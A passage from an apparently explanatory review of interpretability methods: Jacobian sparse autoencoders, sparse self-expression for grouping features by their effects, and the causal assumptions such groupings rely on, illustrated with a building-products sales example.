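The results were mixed for five small transformers that add numbers modulo 113. Such networks use waves of several frequencies, so the method had a known structure to find. It needed fewer interactions than principal components across the attention layer in all five networks, but in only three across the following layer. A clustering algorithm separated the frequencies only sometimes.

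On the language model GPT-2 small, the method gave little improvement. In both sets of coordinates, removing 80% to 95% of interactions raised the loss modestly, and the features were no easier to interpret than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form doesn't work for large language models. They also assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which they acknowledge may be wrong.

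### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders do not require that assumption. They describe a layer's activations with many more features than the layer has dimensions, but use only a few at a time. Farnik and colleagues train one on the inputs to a layer of a language model and another on its outputs. They train both to reconstruct the activations accurately while keeping the Jacobian between the two sets of features sparse. The Jacobian's pattern of zeros depends on the coordinates, so they can look for coordinates that make the pattern simple without changing the language model.

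The experiments used three Pythia language models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. For the largest, a moderate penalty made the Jacobian far sparser and reduced the quality of the reconstructions only slightly. A stronger penalty did more harm, almost all of it to the output-side features. The features were about as interpretable as those of ordinary sparse autoencoders, according to scores from another language model.

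A derivative describes only the effect of a small change, which is a problem for any method that infers mechanisms from a Jacobian. Farnik and colleagues tested this by reducing one input feature by 1, a large change when the median value is 2.5. In the largest model, the derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature for 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs.

Thresholds caused most of the exceptions. In a separate check on the smallest model, the derivative was close to zero for 2.1% of pairs even though the output changed a lot. Typically, the output feature was on a flat part of its curve, just above the point where it switches off, and the reduction pushed it below that point. Of 10,000 curves classified by shape, 88% were straight lines, 10% were lines with a jump and 2% were neither.

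This is reassuring for a Jacobian between two sets of features on either side of one layer. It is weaker evidence for a decoder with several layers, where curvature can build up. The test also changed only one feature at a time, so it could miss interactions that depend on two features changing together. And it covers one layer at a time, so it doesn't trace a circuit through a whole model.

### Grouping language-model features by their effects

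An obvious next step is to group a language model's features by their effects later in the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studies the geometry of these effects. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws on work on sparse subspace clustering, but it studies how features represent concepts. As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply sparse self-expression to the downstream effects of language-model features.

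Grouping features by their effects on later features would require applying El Bouchattaoui's method to the rows of the Jacobian instead of its columns. Each row contains the derivatives of all later features with respect to one earlier feature, and self-expression would have to rebuild each row from the others. Two features would be linked if they push later features in related directions. For 32,000 features, the coefficient matrix would have about a billion entries.

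A more serious difficulty is that only a few features are active at once. Suppose one feature responds to a question in English and another to the same question in French, and both have the same effect on the answer. If they are never active together, at least one of their rows is zero at every word, so the average dot product of their effects is zero and a constant $C$ would probably leave them unlinked. Averaging each feature's effects over only the words where it is active, then comparing the averages, would avoid this problem but hide any effects that vary with context.

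### From groups to causes in the world

A derivative gives the effect of changing a latent inside the model. To treat it as the effect of changing something in the world, an analyst has to assume that the latent corresponds to a real quantity and that the model correctly represents which products that quantity affects.

The four products from earlier show why this matters. Suppose a government grant raises roofing work by one unit. In the model with the true latents, $z_1$ rises by 1, so tile sales rise by 1 and tap sales don't change. In the whitened model, tile sales equal $u_1$, so an analyst could easily mistake $u_1$ for roofing work. Raising $u_1$ by 1 also raises tile sales by 1, but it raises tap sales by 0.9. If the latents are normally distributed, both models give the same distribution of purchases, so no amount of sales data can show which prediction is right.

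**Missing common causes** can also create false groups. El Bouchattaoui points out that LEAP and similar models assume causal sufficiency, meaning that the latents include every common cause of the observed variables. Suppose roofing work $r$ increases sales of battens and tiles, storms $s$ increase sales of tiles and water pumps, and $r$ and $s$ are independent with variance one. Expected sales could then be $r$ for battens, $r+s$ for tiles and $s$ for pumps. A linear decoder with only one latent has the smallest squared error when its derivatives are about 0.71, 1.41 and 0.71. Battens and pumps then have identical gradients, so self-expression can copy one from the other, even though they share no cause and their sales are uncorrelated.

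A model with two latents would avoid this mistake, but in practice nobody knows how many common causes there are. Prices, weather, credit conditions and local building rules could all affect several products.

The groups may also change over time. El Bouchattaoui assumes that each latent affects the same products throughout, which seems reasonable for a product catalogue that rarely changes. But customers may use a product differently by season. Suppose the decoder also receives the month, and customers use a sealant on patios for three summer months and in bathrooms for the other nine. Its gradient is $(1,0)$ in the summer months and $(0,1)$ in the others. A paving product always has the gradient $(1,0)$, and a bathroom product always has $(0,1)$. If we fit the sealant's gradient as a constant combination of these two gradients, the coefficients with the smallest squared error are 0.25 and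 0.75. The sealant then appears to belong to both groups all year, although it belongs to only one in any given month.

El Bouchattaoui suggests letting the affinity matrix change gradually over time, but notes that this version of the method has no guarantees yet. The matrix would also be harder to estimate, because each month's coefficients would come from less data.

Comparing the groups with human labels can't settle these questions. The purchase groups matched Saint-Gobain's product categories better than chance. But exact self-expression gives the same two groups for the true and whitened models of the four products, so both models would get the same score against any set of labels, even though they predict different effects from a roofing grant. Labels are also an uncertain standard, since even experts may disagree about which products belong together, as El Bouchattaoui notes.

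A single run gives no measure of uncertainty, but repeating the training with different random starting weights would show whether the groups are stable. It wouldn't show that they are causal, because the same error could appear in every run. An experiment would be more informative. If a roofing grant went to randomly chosen firms, the merchant could compare their purchases with those of the other firms. A rise in tile and batten sales with no immediate change in tap or pipe sales would support separate causes. If tap and pipe sales also rose at once, the whitened model's prediction would be closer to the truth, although roofing jobs that quickly lead to bathroom jobs could produce the same result.
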